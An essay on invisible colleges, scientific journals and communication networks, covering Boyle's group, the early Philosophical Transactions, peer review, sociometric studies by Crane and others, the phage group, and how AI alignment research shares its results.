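# Invisible colleges, dedicated venues and communication networks in emerging sciences, and the case of AI alignment

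## How researchers exchange results, in print and in private

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers at different institutions who work on the same problems. Its members exchange drafts, meet at small workshops and learn of results months before they are published. New sciences often begin as such networks, with a few dozen to a few hundred people, some of whom later found journals and conferences. Historians, sociologists and mathematical modellers have studied what these networks contribute and what changes once a field has its own journal or conference. These questions matter in practice for AI alignment, a young field that has relied mostly on online forums, preprints and workshops.

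### The origin of the phrase

Robert Boyle, the chemist, wrote of "our invisible college" in a letter of October 1646, when he was nineteen. He asked his former tutor in Geneva, Isaac Marcombes, to bring to England any good books or recipes on farming, which would make him welcome to the college. Boyle mentioned the group again in two letters of 1647, one to Francis Tallents, a Cambridge fellow, and one to Samuel Hartlib, a Londoner who kept up a vast correspondence on useful knowledge. Those three letters are the main evidence that the college existed.

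Most historians now doubt the traditional account of who belonged to the Invisible College. In the eighteenth century Thomas Birch, who edited Boyle's works, identified it with a club of natural philosophers that had met weekly in London since 1645, often at Gresham College, and some of whose members helped to found the Royal Society in 1660. Mabe (2015), in *Henry Oldenburg & the Invention of Journal Publishing*, still describes the "Invisible College" as meeting at Gresham from 1645. Charles Webster's *New Light on the Invisible College* (1974) dated the group to 1646 and linked it instead with Benjamin Worsley, a surgeon who was trying to interest Parliament in a new way of making saltpetre. On this account the college was one of a range of informal groups, and the wider movement eventually led to the Royal Society. Webster also remarked that people had come to apply the "grandiose title"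 to almost any informal group of scientists, as they still do.

The modern sense of "invisible college" comes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who revived the phrase in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price counted scientists and papers and found that, by most measures, science doubled in size every ten to fifteen years. At that rate nobody can read everything in a subject, let alone know everyone in it. Price thought that the leading people cope by forming a group small enough for personal contact, which they maintain by travelling a circuit of institutions, research centres and conferences where they meet. Later writers have disputed how large these groups are and where their boundaries lie, but for now it is enough to define them as researchers at different institutions who work on the same problems and regularly tell each other about their work.

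The network is a group of people. It is narrower than the specialty, which includes everyone who works on a subject and everything they publish, so a researcher can contribute to a specialty for years without hearing from anyone in its invisible college. A channel is any means by which work reaches other researchers, such as a letter, a mailing list or a website. A venue is a channel, such as a journal or a conference, whose editors or organisers select what it carries and put its name to it. A venue is archival if the published version is permanent and citable and the authors may not publish the same work elsewhere. Boyle's college had letters and meetings but no venue, and the first scientific journal came almost twenty years later.

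### What a journal is for

Henry Oldenburg, Secretary of the Royal Society, published the first issue of *Philosophical Transactions* on 6 March 1665. The Royal Society's *History of Philosophical Transactions* describes how he drew on his correspondence with people across Europe to produce a monthly journal that sold for a shilling, partly in the hope of making money.

Letters between Oldenburg and Boyle, which Mabe reproduces, show what the two men wanted from it. In November 1664 Oldenburg wrote that the Society must take care to register "the person and time of any new matter", so that the honour of an invention stayed with its inventor. He expected people to share their discoveries more freely if they were sure of getting credit. The following August Boyle reported that colleagues in Oxford were nervous that others might claim their experiments if these became known before Oldenburg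 had registered them with a date. Oldenburg agreed that the fear was reasonable and offered to register whatever they sent him. Boyle also liked the thought of having his papers preserved in a collection that was likely to last.

Oldenburg and Boyle were therefore thinking from the start about recording who was first, spreading the news and preserving it. The same can't be said of certification, which means signalling that a piece of work has passed a recognised check, so that outsiders can rely on the signal without judging the work themselves. Today the usual check is peer review, in which an editor or committee sends the manuscript to other researchers who know the subject and uses their reports to decide whether to publish, often after asking for changes.

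Mabe, who was then head of STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, traces peer review to an order of the Royal Society's council on 1 March 1665, days before the first issue of the *Philosophical Transactions*. The historians Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965*, point out that nobody used the term "peer review" until the early 1970s. Their companion essay, Cambridge University Press' *What does peer review do?*, rejects the seventeenth-century origin outright. In the Society's archives they found written referees' reports from the 1830s onwards, but no general association between refereeing and "quality control" until the middle of the twentieth century. In between, referees helped to make a decision look like the collective judgement of a community, which protected the Society's reputation. By the early 1900s they were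 also supposed to judge whether a paper deserved the cost of its pages and illustrations, though the historians add that they were not very good at this. The Society repeatedly denied that publication in its journals guaranteed the truth of anything, but authors still treated it as a mark of prestige, and British universities came to give it weight when they rewarded people.

Moxham and Fyfe's dating is the better one to follow, because they spent five years on the journal's history, while Mabe's claim is a heading on a lecture slide. By their dating, scientists ran useful journals for a very long time without peer review in the modern sense. Certification can therefore be separated from the other functions, and a new field could in principle acquire a journal's functions one at a time.

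Digital librarians made this point explicit around the turn of the century. In *Rethinking Scholarly Communication*, Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004) adopted a list of functions that Roosendaal and Geurts had drawn up in 1997. The list includes the four jobs already mentioned and a fifth, rewarding researchers, because universities decide whom to hire and promote partly by where people have published and who has cited them. The publisher of a printed journal handled nearly all of these jobs together. It recorded the date a manuscript arrived, arranged the refereeing and distributed the result, and the journal's reputation helped the author's career. Only preservation was spread across many institutions, because libraries all over the world kept their own copies. *Biomedical publishing* (2023) treats this combination of jobs as a leftover from before the web and argues that separating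 them has become feasible.

### Preprints, conferences, workshops and forums

Each of the other channels does some of these jobs and leaves the rest undone.

| | Records who was first | Certifies | Spreads | Preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or email | Only for the people who hold a copy | No | To people the writer knows | By luck |
| Preprint on a public server | Yes, with a public date | Barely | To anyone, within days | Yes, while the server and its copies last |
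| Workshop | Roughly, by the date of the meeting | Lightly | To those in the room, and often on a website | Usually not |
| Machine-learning conference | Yes | Yes | Widely, after some months | Yes, in published proceedings |
| Online forum | Yes, by the date of the post | Only through votes and comments | To its readers, within hours | While somebody runs the site |
| Journal | Yes, by the date of receipt | Yes | Widely but slowly | Yes |

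A preprint is a complete paper that its authors circulate before peer review, or without it. Most preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science go to arXiv, a free server that opened in 1991 and that CERN Courier (2026) calls the main channel for circulating papers in those subjects ahead of review. Van de Sompel (2000), in *Closing Keynote Address*, judged that preprints provided registration and awareness but not certification, archiving or reward. Four years later, Van de Sompel and colleagues rated arXiv more favorably. They counted its copies on mirror sites as archiving. They also credited it with a basic form of certification, because established researchers endorse new submitters and volunteers lightly filter submissions, but they knew of no institution that formally rewarded anyone for posting there. Their low ratings for certification and reward are worth taking seriously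 because they built preprint systems and wanted them to succeed.

ArXiv's light screening of submissions is now under strain. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 in the same month two years earlier and 9,869 in 2016, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make papers quicker to produce. Since October 2026 arXiv has limited how often each person can submit, as a stopgap while its staff improve their moderation. Authors who leave unchecked output from a language model in a paper, such as references to works that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. ArXiv's computer science section has also stopped taking review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) until a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, which reverses the usual order of preprint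 first and venue second. This change will affect a field more than most if it relies heavily on argument and has few venues.

In machine learning, the papers that count most usually appear at conferences, whereas in most sciences researchers give talks at conferences and publish the papers that count later in journals. The leading machine learning conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, take full papers by a fixed deadline, send each to several reviewers, let the authors reply to the reports, and announce decisions a few months later. The organisers then publish the accepted papers as permanent proceedings. An acceptance from one of these conferences generally counts for more in hiring than a journal article does, and many researchers in the field seldom submit to journals. Conferences give them a decision on a known date, which suits a subject where a result can be out of date within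 a year. However, reviewers have thousands of papers to assess in the same few weeks, and a paper usually gets only one exchange between authors and reviewers, where a journal editor might have asked for two or three rounds of revision.

Workshops are small events, often a single day long, that researchers organise around one topic. In machine learning they usually take place alongside a big conference. The organisers ask for short papers or unfinished work and review them lightly. Most machine-learning workshops are deliberately non-archival, so that authors can show early results, collect objections, and still send the finished paper to a conference. An outsider learns fairly little from a workshop acceptance. For participants, the meeting may matter more than the papers, since it is one of the few occasions when a scattered network gathers in one room.

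On a forum, authors post first, and any review comes afterwards from whoever chooses to respond. The criticism can be quick and expert, but it may never come, because no editor has asked anyone to read the post. Readers also vote on posts. Regular users learn what a high score means, but a university or government department has no way of knowing, so the score is a poor credential even when the voters' judgement is good.

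### AI alignment

AI alignment, part of the wider field of AI safety, is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Its researchers work in universities, small non-profit organisations and the companies that build the most capable systems. Much of their discussion takes place on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked but more selective site that opened in 2018, where members post research. The Alignment Forum falls between a channel and a venue because it screens its members more strictly than their individual posts. Alignment researchers also put preprints on arXiv, publish reports on company and personal websites, share drafts privately, hold workshops, and send papers to general machine-learning conferences. Until 2026, when a group began to set up a peer-reviewed journal for the field, they relied on these channels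 far more than on journals.

Alignment researchers can already put a public date on an idea, spread it within hours and, for most kinds of paper, store it on arXiv, all without a dedicated venue. Certification is harder to get, as is the credit from universities and funders that comes with it, especially for conceptual work that has no experiments to show a machine-learning reviewer. A dedicated venue might provide both. It would also take up the time of the few people competent to review, and it could let alignment researchers drift away from machine learning, the much larger field whose systems they hope to influence. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks for such a young field is an open question.

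## Surveys of who communicates with whom

Price revived the phrase "invisible college" in 1963 to describe groups he had noticed but had not surveyed. Over the following decade, several sociologists and information scientists tried to check whether such groups existed. Some used sociometric surveys, which ask people whom they talk to, work with or learn from, and mapped the answers. Others used publications, and counted two researchers as connected if they had written a paper together or if one had cited the other. Both methods have weaknesses. Publications are easier to collect than survey answers, but two people can cite each other for years without ever speaking.

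### How large the groups are

The description that later writers quote most often comes from a 1966 article by Price and Donald Beaver. It describes an "in-group" in each of the busier, more competitive sciences, whose members reckon that they are in touch with everyone who contributes much to the subject in all the countries where it is strong. They travel the circuit that Price had described in 1963, and they also send one another drafts and work together. Writers tend to credit the description to Price alone because it appears in the 1986 edition of his book. Garfield (2005), who had helped to write the foreword to that edition, pointed out in *Price DJD and Beaver DD. "Collaboration in an Invisible College"* that its acknowledgements failed to name Beaver as co-author.

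Price put the limit for such personal contact at about a hundred members. In a passage quoted in *Invisible college* (Harvey, 2012), he added that members feel more loyal to the group than to the institution that employs them, and that within a few years everybody who counts has worked with everybody else. The number of possible pairs among n people, n(n − 1)/2, grows much faster than the group itself, which makes the limit plausible. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs, while a group of 386, less than four times as large, has 74,305, fifteen times as many. Each member's own list of colleagues grows only from 99 to 385, but that is still more people than most researchers could write to regularly.

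Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, used citations to reach a similar size. He had found that new papers cite recent papers far more than their share, and that these citations tie the papers into clumps with few links between them. A typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, with a range of 50 to 200. In the same year he suggested that each narrow strip of the research front was the work of at most "a few hundred" people, a figure that Chandrasekharan, Zaka and colleagues (2020) repeat in *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs*. These are estimates of the size of a specialty, meaning the number of people who publish on the same thing. Price thought that one could often identify such a clump with an invisible college, but he could not tell from citations whether its members had ever met.

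Price later proposed that the elite of a field numbers about the square root of the whole field. A field of 10,000 would have an elite of 100, the size of an invisible college, but a field of 400 would have an elite of only 20. The rule therefore agrees with the ceiling of a hundred only when the field is large.

The rule rests on Price's claim that a group of authors as large as the square root of the total number writes about half of all publications. In a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand would write half the papers and, he guessed, 70 to 80% of the important ones. He also thought that most authors who publish one or two papers never publish again, so a literature growing by 7% a year might gain 17% new authors and lose 10%.

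Later counts in several disciplines have mostly failed to confirm the productivity law, which holds that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. An older law, which Alfred Lotka proposed in 1926, fits better: the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². Price reported much the same pattern in his book. For every 100 scientists with a single article, he found 25 with two, about 11 with three and about six with four, according to *A foundational text in scientometrics* (2023), a review of the book. The evidence supports the general claim that a few people write a great deal and most write very little, but the square root is a much less reliable figure and should not be used to predict how many people lead a field.

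### The authors in one mailing group

In 1966, Price and Beaver published an early attempt to look inside an actual group. They studied the first of the Information Exchange Groups, the mailing groups through which the US National Institutes of Health circulated unreviewed papers. This one covered electron transfer and oxidative phosphorylation, the chemistry by which cells turn food into usable energy. According to a summary by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, the group had 517 members, 62% of them in the United States and the rest in 27 other countries, and circulated 533 memos. The memos carried 1,239 authors' names, a little over two per memo, and two remained the most common number of authors throughout the five years of the study.

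Most of the authors contributed to only one memo, while the 30 most active each contributed to six or more. Price and Beaver concluded that the group had a small nucleus of very active researchers, surrounded by people who collaborated with them once. They also found several separate groups within the membership and judged that collaboration was central to how all of them worked.

The mailing group had 517 people, five times Price's ceiling for an invisible college, so it is better described as a channel with one or more invisible colleges inside it. The Institutes kept a list of members, so the researchers did not have to decide who belonged, which was a big advantage over most later studies. However, Price and Beaver measured contact only by joint authorship of memos, and someone who wrote one memo in five years might have read every other memo and telephoned the authors. Chandrasekharan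 and colleagues also object that one group from the early 1960s is a tiny sample of science.

### Crane's questionnaires

Price wanted sociologists to study the subject, and he invited several who were starting to do so to a small meeting in his office at Yale. Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* that the guests included herself, Susan Crawford, Gerald Zaltman and Nicholas Mullins, who later described the stages through which new research groups pass. They wanted to know whether scientists in a research area talked to one another or only read each other's work.

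The best-known study of invisible colleges is Diana Crane's 1972 book, which combined publication data with questionnaires on two research areas. One was the mathematics of finite groups, with 102 authors, and the other was rural sociology on how farmers take up new practices, with 221. *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists*, her 1969 paper on the rural sociology results, proposed that a research area has a social organisation if its authors have more ties with each other than with people who have not published in it, and if some of them take a larger part in its social life than others.

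Crane surveyed the rural sociologists by post about several kinds of relationship and analysed the answers with a method of James Coleman's. The method starts from a matrix with a row and a column for every scientist, and a 1 wherever the person in the row has named the person in the column. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes from each person to every other. If a student names only her supervisor, and the supervisor names a leading figure in the field, the product has a 1 where the student's row meets the leading figure's column. Further multiplications find longer routes. Crane could therefore see who was within reach of whom, including people who had never been in touch directly.

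Crane had hypothesised that members of an organised area would have more ties with each other than with outsiders. The first result went against this, because respondents named outsiders about as often as people in their own area. *Diana Crane* (2011), a blogger's summary of the article, gives the split as 51 for outsiders to 49 for members. Crane argued that the outsiders were scattered. Respondents named only one of them more than ten times, so no group of outsiders could have had as much influence as the area's own leaders.

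The leaders stood out much more clearly. According to the same summary, Crane sorted 147 of the authors by how much they had written and whether they were still working in the area. Eight had written more than ten papers each, and all eight were still active. Another 20 had written between four and ten papers, and nine had left. The remaining 119 had written fewer than four, and 86 had left. The less productive authors had few ties with one another, but a tie with even one of the highly productive scientists brought an author into a large network of communication and influence. Crane compared this to a "social circle", in which each member knows only a few of the others.

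Part of this pattern could come from how people answer questionnaires. Crane conceded that her respondents might forget some contacts, and might report prestigious colleagues more readily than obscure ones. If everybody overstates their acquaintance with the same eight people, a map of the answers will show those eight connecting the field, even if the real conversations are spread more evenly. However, the eight had also written papers with many of the others and supervised many of their theses, and these ties depend less on memory. The star-shaped network is therefore probably real, though the questionnaires may exaggerate it.

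Crane also analysed the variables in every publication over 25 years to find out when the area's new ideas had appeared. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) reports the results. About a third of the innovations dated from the early period when only 5% of the eventual authors (about eleven people, if these were the same 221 authors) had published anything. The most widely used innovations seem to have spread by personal influence, and only when highly visible scientists took them up. In the last decade studied, authors produced fewer innovations and adopted fewer of other people's.

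The early burst of innovations is partly a result of counting each new variable as an innovation. The first papers in an area are bound to contain many of them, because nobody has used any variables there before. But later authors kept using the variables that so few people had devised, which suggests that a specialty's habits form while the group is small enough to meet in one room, well before it is likely to have a journal.

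### Sleep researchers, before and after email

Susan Crawford, another of the guests at Yale, surveyed scientists who studied sleep. *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research* (Crawford, 1971) reported that 73% of them belonged to a single informal network. A core of scientists at its centre received a disproportionate number of the contacts. They also published more than the others and had more citations and readers. News that reached the core could get to 95% of the network through at most one intermediary.

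If 73% of the scientists were in the network and the core could reach 95% of those, the core could reach about 69% of sleep researchers, leaving nearly a third out of reach. A mailing list or a journal would matter most to that third, who had no informal contact to rely on. Crawford's figure describes how far news could travel through the network, as she did not follow a piece of news to see how far it spread.

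Twenty-six years later, Roehrs ran a similar survey in a neighbouring subject, excessive daytime sleepiness, to find out whether email had changed anything (*A Study of Social Organization in Science in the Age of Computer-Mediated-Communication*, 1997). She identified 101 investigators in the United States and asked them to name everyone they contacted about their work at least three times a year. She found one network of 47 people, with an invisible college of six at its centre, as well as five small separate groups and 39 isolated individuals. Of those who answered, 79% used electronic communication to discuss their work. Roehrs concluded that it had brought more people into informal discussion, mainly from the edges of the field, but had not changed the basic structure.

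Only 49% of her scientists replied, so it is hard to tell whether those who appeared isolated really were. The survey detects a tie only if at least one of the two people replies. If half the people fail to reply at random, neither person replies in about a quarter of all pairs, and the survey misses any contact between them. Some of the 39 isolated scientists may have had many colleagues but not replied, and their colleagues may not have replied either. The small core is more believable, because it takes many replies to place someone there.

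### Weak ties

The rural sociologists Crane studied looked outside their area for half of their contacts, and a theory that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1973 helps to explain why this might be useful. Granovetter measured the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend on it, how intense and intimate it is, and how much they do for each other. A weak tie is an occasional or distant contact. If one person is close to two others, those two will probably meet, so strong ties collect inside clusters whose members all hear the same news. Granovetter called a tie between two people with no contact in common a "local bridge". He expected every local bridge to be weak, since a strong one would soon produce mutual acquaintances. He argued that new information travels between clusters mainly over local bridges.

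Noah Friedkin tested the argument on biologists in seven departments of one university (*A Test of Structural Features of Granovetter's Strength of Weak Ties Theory*, 1980). He sent 136 faculty members a list of their colleagues and asked, for each name, whether they knew the person's work, had read it or heard it presented, and had talked with the person about it. He also asked the same questions about the person's current work. Ninety-seven people (71.3%) replied. Friedkin counted a tie wherever at least one of a pair had talked with the other about the other's current research. He classed the tie as strong if they had discussed both people's research and weak if they had discussed only one's.

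He found 712 ties, of which 69% were weak. All 11 local bridges were weak, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Weak ties made up 77% of the ties between departments and 65% of those within them. Closer colleagues also shared more contacts, as Granovetter had predicted. In one typical comparison, pairs with no tie had 6% of their combined contacts in common, weakly tied pairs had 23%, and strongly tied pairs had 33%.

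Friedkin then simulated the removal of ties. Removing the 11 local bridges cut the number of pairs exactly two steps apart by 115, about 4% of the original 2,725. Removing 11 other weak ties, chosen at random, cut it by about 17, and removing 11 strong ties cut it by about 5. Nearly everyone was still within three steps of everyone else. Biologists on one campus have many routes to each other, and weak ties presumably matter more between universities, where there are fewer routes.

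Missing replies also limit this study. The 97 respondents form 4,656 pairs, about half of the 9,180 pairs among all 136 people. Two people who seem to have no contact in common may share one who did not reply. Friedkin himself warned that he had shown where the weak ties were, but not that information regularly passed along them. The two people joined by a local bridge have no mutual colleague who might repeat a message, so the bridge may occasionally carry important news but still be a poor way to keep two groups informed.

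Openness to outsiders was central to Crane's book. She thought that a specialty needs some closure, or its results never build on each other, but also needs ideas from elsewhere, or it becomes dogmatic. She contrasted invisible colleges with "schools", whose disciples accept a leader's system uncritically and reject outside influence. Her example, which she took from the psychologist David Krantz, was the followers of B. F. Skinner. In a passage that Harvey reproduces, she remarked that a school that founds its own journal "can by-pass the criticism of referees from other areas", which is a serious objection to dedicated venues. Her data cannot settle how often the objection applies, because she considered both of the areas she surveyed to be open.

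Weak ties also raise a problem for the questionnaires. Crane thought it an advantage that people asked about their influences would name only the most important ones. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, replied that if Granovetter was right, the contacts respondents were least likely to think of might have brought in the new ideas. Collins also quoted a theoretical physicist who had told another sociologist that people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them.

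His more basic complaint was about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through personal contact and not from written instructions. Learning to do a kind of research is like learning a language, and few people could list whom they learned it from. A map of remembered conversations may therefore omit this learning altogether. If so, the surveys understate what personal contact does for a field, and a journal could not fully replace it.

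### What counts as a member

To measure an invisible college, a researcher has to decide who might be in it. In 1975 the sociologists Michael Mulkay, Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar argued that research networks have no clear boundaries, because people drift in and out and many belong to several at once. The choice of boundary affects nearly every number in these studies. If Crane had left out her 86 short-stay authors, her rural sociologists would have looked like a fairly compact group with a few leaders. Crawford's 73% likewise depends on who counted as a sleep researcher.

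Daryl Chubin compiled a bibliography of more than 300 works on the subject. In *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), he listed some of the names that researchers had used for what they were studying, among them "social circle", "cluster", "problem area", "coherent group" and "school of thought", and complained that their meanings changed with the discipline and mood of the user. He also warned that a "specialty" might be the observer's own creation. An analyst who collects papers on a topic will always find a few persistent authors and many occasional ones, and can easily mistake them for a core and its followers. Chubin preferred to speak of research circles, which have no formal leader or fixed boundary, and which people join and leave as their problems change.

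In 1990, the communication researcher Leah Lievrouw argued that scholars had defined invisible colleges by informal communication but had often measured documents instead, such as citations and co-authored papers. They had found structures in the literature and assumed that these reflected conversations. She wanted the term to refer to the informal communication itself, which researchers would have to study by observing or interviewing people.

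Alesia Zuccala replied in *Modeling the Invisible College* (2006) that structure and communication are both essential and can be reconciled. She defined an invisible college as a set of scholars who share an interest in a subject specialty, often publish on it, and communicate both formally and informally to advance it, although they may work far apart. In her model, a researcher should examine the specialty, the people in it and the setting in which they use information. This is a sensible way to organise a study because it keeps the literature and the people distinct. It does not solve Lievrouw's problem, because researchers still have to collect evidence of informal communication.

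In a recent study, Chandrasekharan and colleagues grouped 2.16 million articles connected with immunology by citation, using two clustering methods and keeping the groups on which the two closely agreed. Two of the co-authors, both specialists in biomedical peer review, read the titles and abstracts in a sample of the groups and found that most of the tightly linked ones had a recognisable theme. The team suggested that the people who wrote the articles in such a group may form a real community. They may well do so, but nobody asked them whether they had ever exchanged a draft. The method finds specialties on a scale that Price could not have attempted, but it does not show which of them contain an invisible college.

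### Snapshots of a moving subject

Crane also argued in her book that informal contact makes a field's literature grow quickly, then level off as the interesting problems run out, in an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Areas whose researchers had little contact with each other would grow in a straight line. Chubin reports that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who reviewed the book, thought straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well. Hagstrom also suggested that the weakly organised areas might be very young, very old, or without a home in any discipline. In that case, the lack of contact could result from a field's age or position and have little to do with causing slow growth. Harvey makes a related complaint that the reasoning is circular, because people who assume that rapid growth requires an invisible college will look for one in any growing field.

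The timing of Crane's survey adds to the difficulty. The rural sociologists she studied were losing interest in their subject by the late 1960s. In a history of that research, Valente attributes this to a farm surplus, which had reduced support for work on new farming methods, and to a feeling that most of the interesting questions had been answered. Crane was mapping the network near its end, when many of its authors had already left. The network may have looked quite different when its first eleven or so authors were starting out.

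In 1989 Crane called her own model "in a sense, highly speculative" and said that the data had been very limited. The model had to explain how social structures in science change, but each of the studies behind it had looked at a single point in time. She added that later work had mostly supported her book, citing a 1975 article by Mulkay, Gilbert and Woolgar, who had doubted that research networks have clear boundaries. Their doubt is compatible with the book because a network can have a clear centre without clear boundaries, and the surveys repeatedly found such a centre. The surveys could not establish whether close contact had made these fields grow or whether growth had given people more colleagues to talk to.

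## Case histories of groups that became fields, and of some that declined

A historian who follows one group for several decades can see whether close contact came before or after the field grew, which Crane's single survey could not show. Chubin quotes the sociologist David Edge's remark that a specialty may have done its best work before anyone studies it. Case histories avoid part of this problem because letters, course records and publications survive from the years before sociologists took an interest. Their weakness is that historians mostly write about groups that succeeded.

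### Mullins's four stages

Nicholas Mullins, who attended Price's meeting at Yale, produced the best-known account of how a group turns into a field. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, followed the phage group, whose members studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and helped found molecular biology. He looked for four kinds of tie: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, the training of a student by a teacher, and work in the same laboratory. He divided the group's history into four stages according to which of these ties its members had. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes the stages in detail.

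Mullins called the starting point a paradigm group, after Thomas Kuhn's term for the assumptions and model solutions that scientists in a field share. It consists of two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may never have met, none is training students in the new approach, and each has other work.

A communication network forms when some of these people begin to talk regularly, usually in twos and threes. The pairs change often, and the members hardly think of themselves as a group. They recruit one another and take on students, but the network doesn't develop further unless somebody has a research success around this time. This stage is the closest to Price's invisible college, though Mullins's networks are smaller. Towards the end of the stage, a successful network may agree on what to work on and how, and publish a statement of its programme.

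In a cluster, at least three researchers with doctorates, and some graduate students, work closely together at one or a few institutions. They know that they are a group, and both they and outsiders have a name for it. They write more papers together and talk less to people with other interests. The cluster is still fragile because it depends on personal ties between people who soon move on.

Finally, the cluster becomes a specialty, which Mullins defined more narrowly than most writers, as a subject with its own posts and a regular way of training people to fill them. By now the students have become successful and taken jobs elsewhere, so the cluster breaks up. Researchers know about each other's work without necessarily knowing each other, and Mullins thought they lost their community spirit as a result.

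Mullins expected most groups to fail before this point. Those that succeeded needed a research programme, somewhere to train students, an organiser and money. Harvey objects that Mullins did not try to explain how scientists get the money and the posts, which may decide whether a group succeeds.

### The phage group

Phage research had nearly died out by the mid-1930s, according to the preface to Adams's textbook *Bacteriophages* (1959). Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, came across it at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Emory Ellis was growing phages with very simple equipment. Ellis showed him a dish covered with bacteria, in which each small clear spot marked where a single virus particle had multiplied. Researchers could measure how viruses reproduce by counting the spots, and Delbrück hoped to learn from this how genes reproduce.

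During the early 1940s Delbrück began to work with Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey, and the three men became the nucleus of the group. Most phage researchers then used strains they had isolated themselves, so they could not compare results. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, from National Academies Press, recounts that in 1944 Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" under which researchers would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Caltech adds that the group decided to set aside 25 years of earlier results. The treaty did much of what a journal's reporting standards might do, and the group was small enough to adopt it simply by agreement.

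In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, with the support of its director, Milislav Demerec. Delbrück was the main instructor for the first three years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers, because he wanted biology to become more quantitative. The course ran every year for 26 years and taught well over 400 people, including the physicist Leo Szilard. About 130 people took it in the first ten years, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

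That is nearly a quarter, a high proportion for a summer course, although some of the 30 would probably have entered the field anyway. The course also trained its own teachers, such as Mark Adams, who took it in its second year, taught it almost every summer afterwards, and wrote a guide to the methods. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy (2024) credits this course and its successors with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world, helped by the manuals their instructors published.

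Between summers, the group had a newsletter, the Phage Information Service, which Caltech Archives list among the activities documented in Delbrück's papers. A newsletter suited the group because its members had learned the same methods and then returned to laboratories far apart. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the courses and meetings, since many of the same people would have taken part in all three.

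Delbrück accepted a chair at Caltech at the end of 1946, and his laboratory became the group's base. Visitors came from Paris, Copenhagen and Geneva, and the Pasteur Institute in Paris later became a second centre. Until 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. Delbrück organised a phage meeting in 1947 that eight people attended. From 1950 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor and eventually drew hundreds.

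These events fit Mullins's stages roughly as follows. The dates are approximate because one stage ran into the next.

| Stage | Period | The phage group at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm group | From 1937 | Delbrück and Ellis at Caltech, and a few people elsewhere |
| Communication network | About 1941 to 1946 | A nucleus of three, their collaborators, and the first students on the course |
| Cluster | 1947 to the early 1950s | Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech; eight people at the first meeting |
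| Specialty | From the mid-1950s | Perhaps 100 people in basic phage research by 1959; annual meetings that grew to hundreds |

In the early 1950s, Delbrück became interested in how organisms sense light and began studying the fungus *Phycomyces*. Phage research continued without him as its leader, which is good evidence that it had become a specialty in Mullins's sense.

The course fits the scheme less well. Mullins treated regular training as a mark of the final stage, but the phage group was running a course two years before its first meeting. If the early classes were of average size, about 13 students, the course trained three times as many people in its first two summers as came to that meeting. The training looks more like a cause of the group's growth than a result of it.

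### Leaders, a base and an opponent

In the same year as his phage paper, Mullins and the information scientist Belver Griffith compared several tightly knit groups from different disciplines. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) summarises their conclusion that major changes tend to start in small, socially coherent groups. Each group had an intellectual leader, whose ideas set its direction, and an organiser, who found money, arranged meetings and placed students in jobs. One person could fill both roles. The groups also had a base where newcomers could learn the approach from its originators, and a sense of working against something, such as a rival theory or a complacent discipline.

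Griffith and Mullins distinguished revolutionary groups, which broke with their discipline, from elite groups, which stayed within it. Colleagues already respect an elite group's work, so its members can publish in the discipline's journals and find jobs in its departments. A revolutionary group rejects the discipline's standards for publishing and hiring. Its members may therefore have to set up their own courses, meetings and publications, and they depend much more on each other.

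This distinction helps identify who needs a dedicated venue, but some groups fall on both sides of it. The phage workers discarded most of the earlier research on their subject, as revolutionaries might. Yet in 1946 Delbrück had offers of senior posts from Cold Spring Harbor, Caltech and the universities of Illinois and Manchester, and Vanderbilt, his employer, promised him whatever he wanted to stay. A group can reject the old methods and still be popular with universities if its results impress people who do not share its approach.

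### What the laser builders could not learn from print

Students on the phage course learned at the bench from people who had already done the experiments. Collins's study of laser builders helps explain why this might work better than sending students the papers. The builders he studied were making the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built one by 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

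In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The early articles mainly established who had been first. One Canadian told him that an article always has enough in it to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

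The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Collins mapped 12 transfers of know-how, and in four of them somebody spent a long period at another laboratory. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had already built a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and failed.

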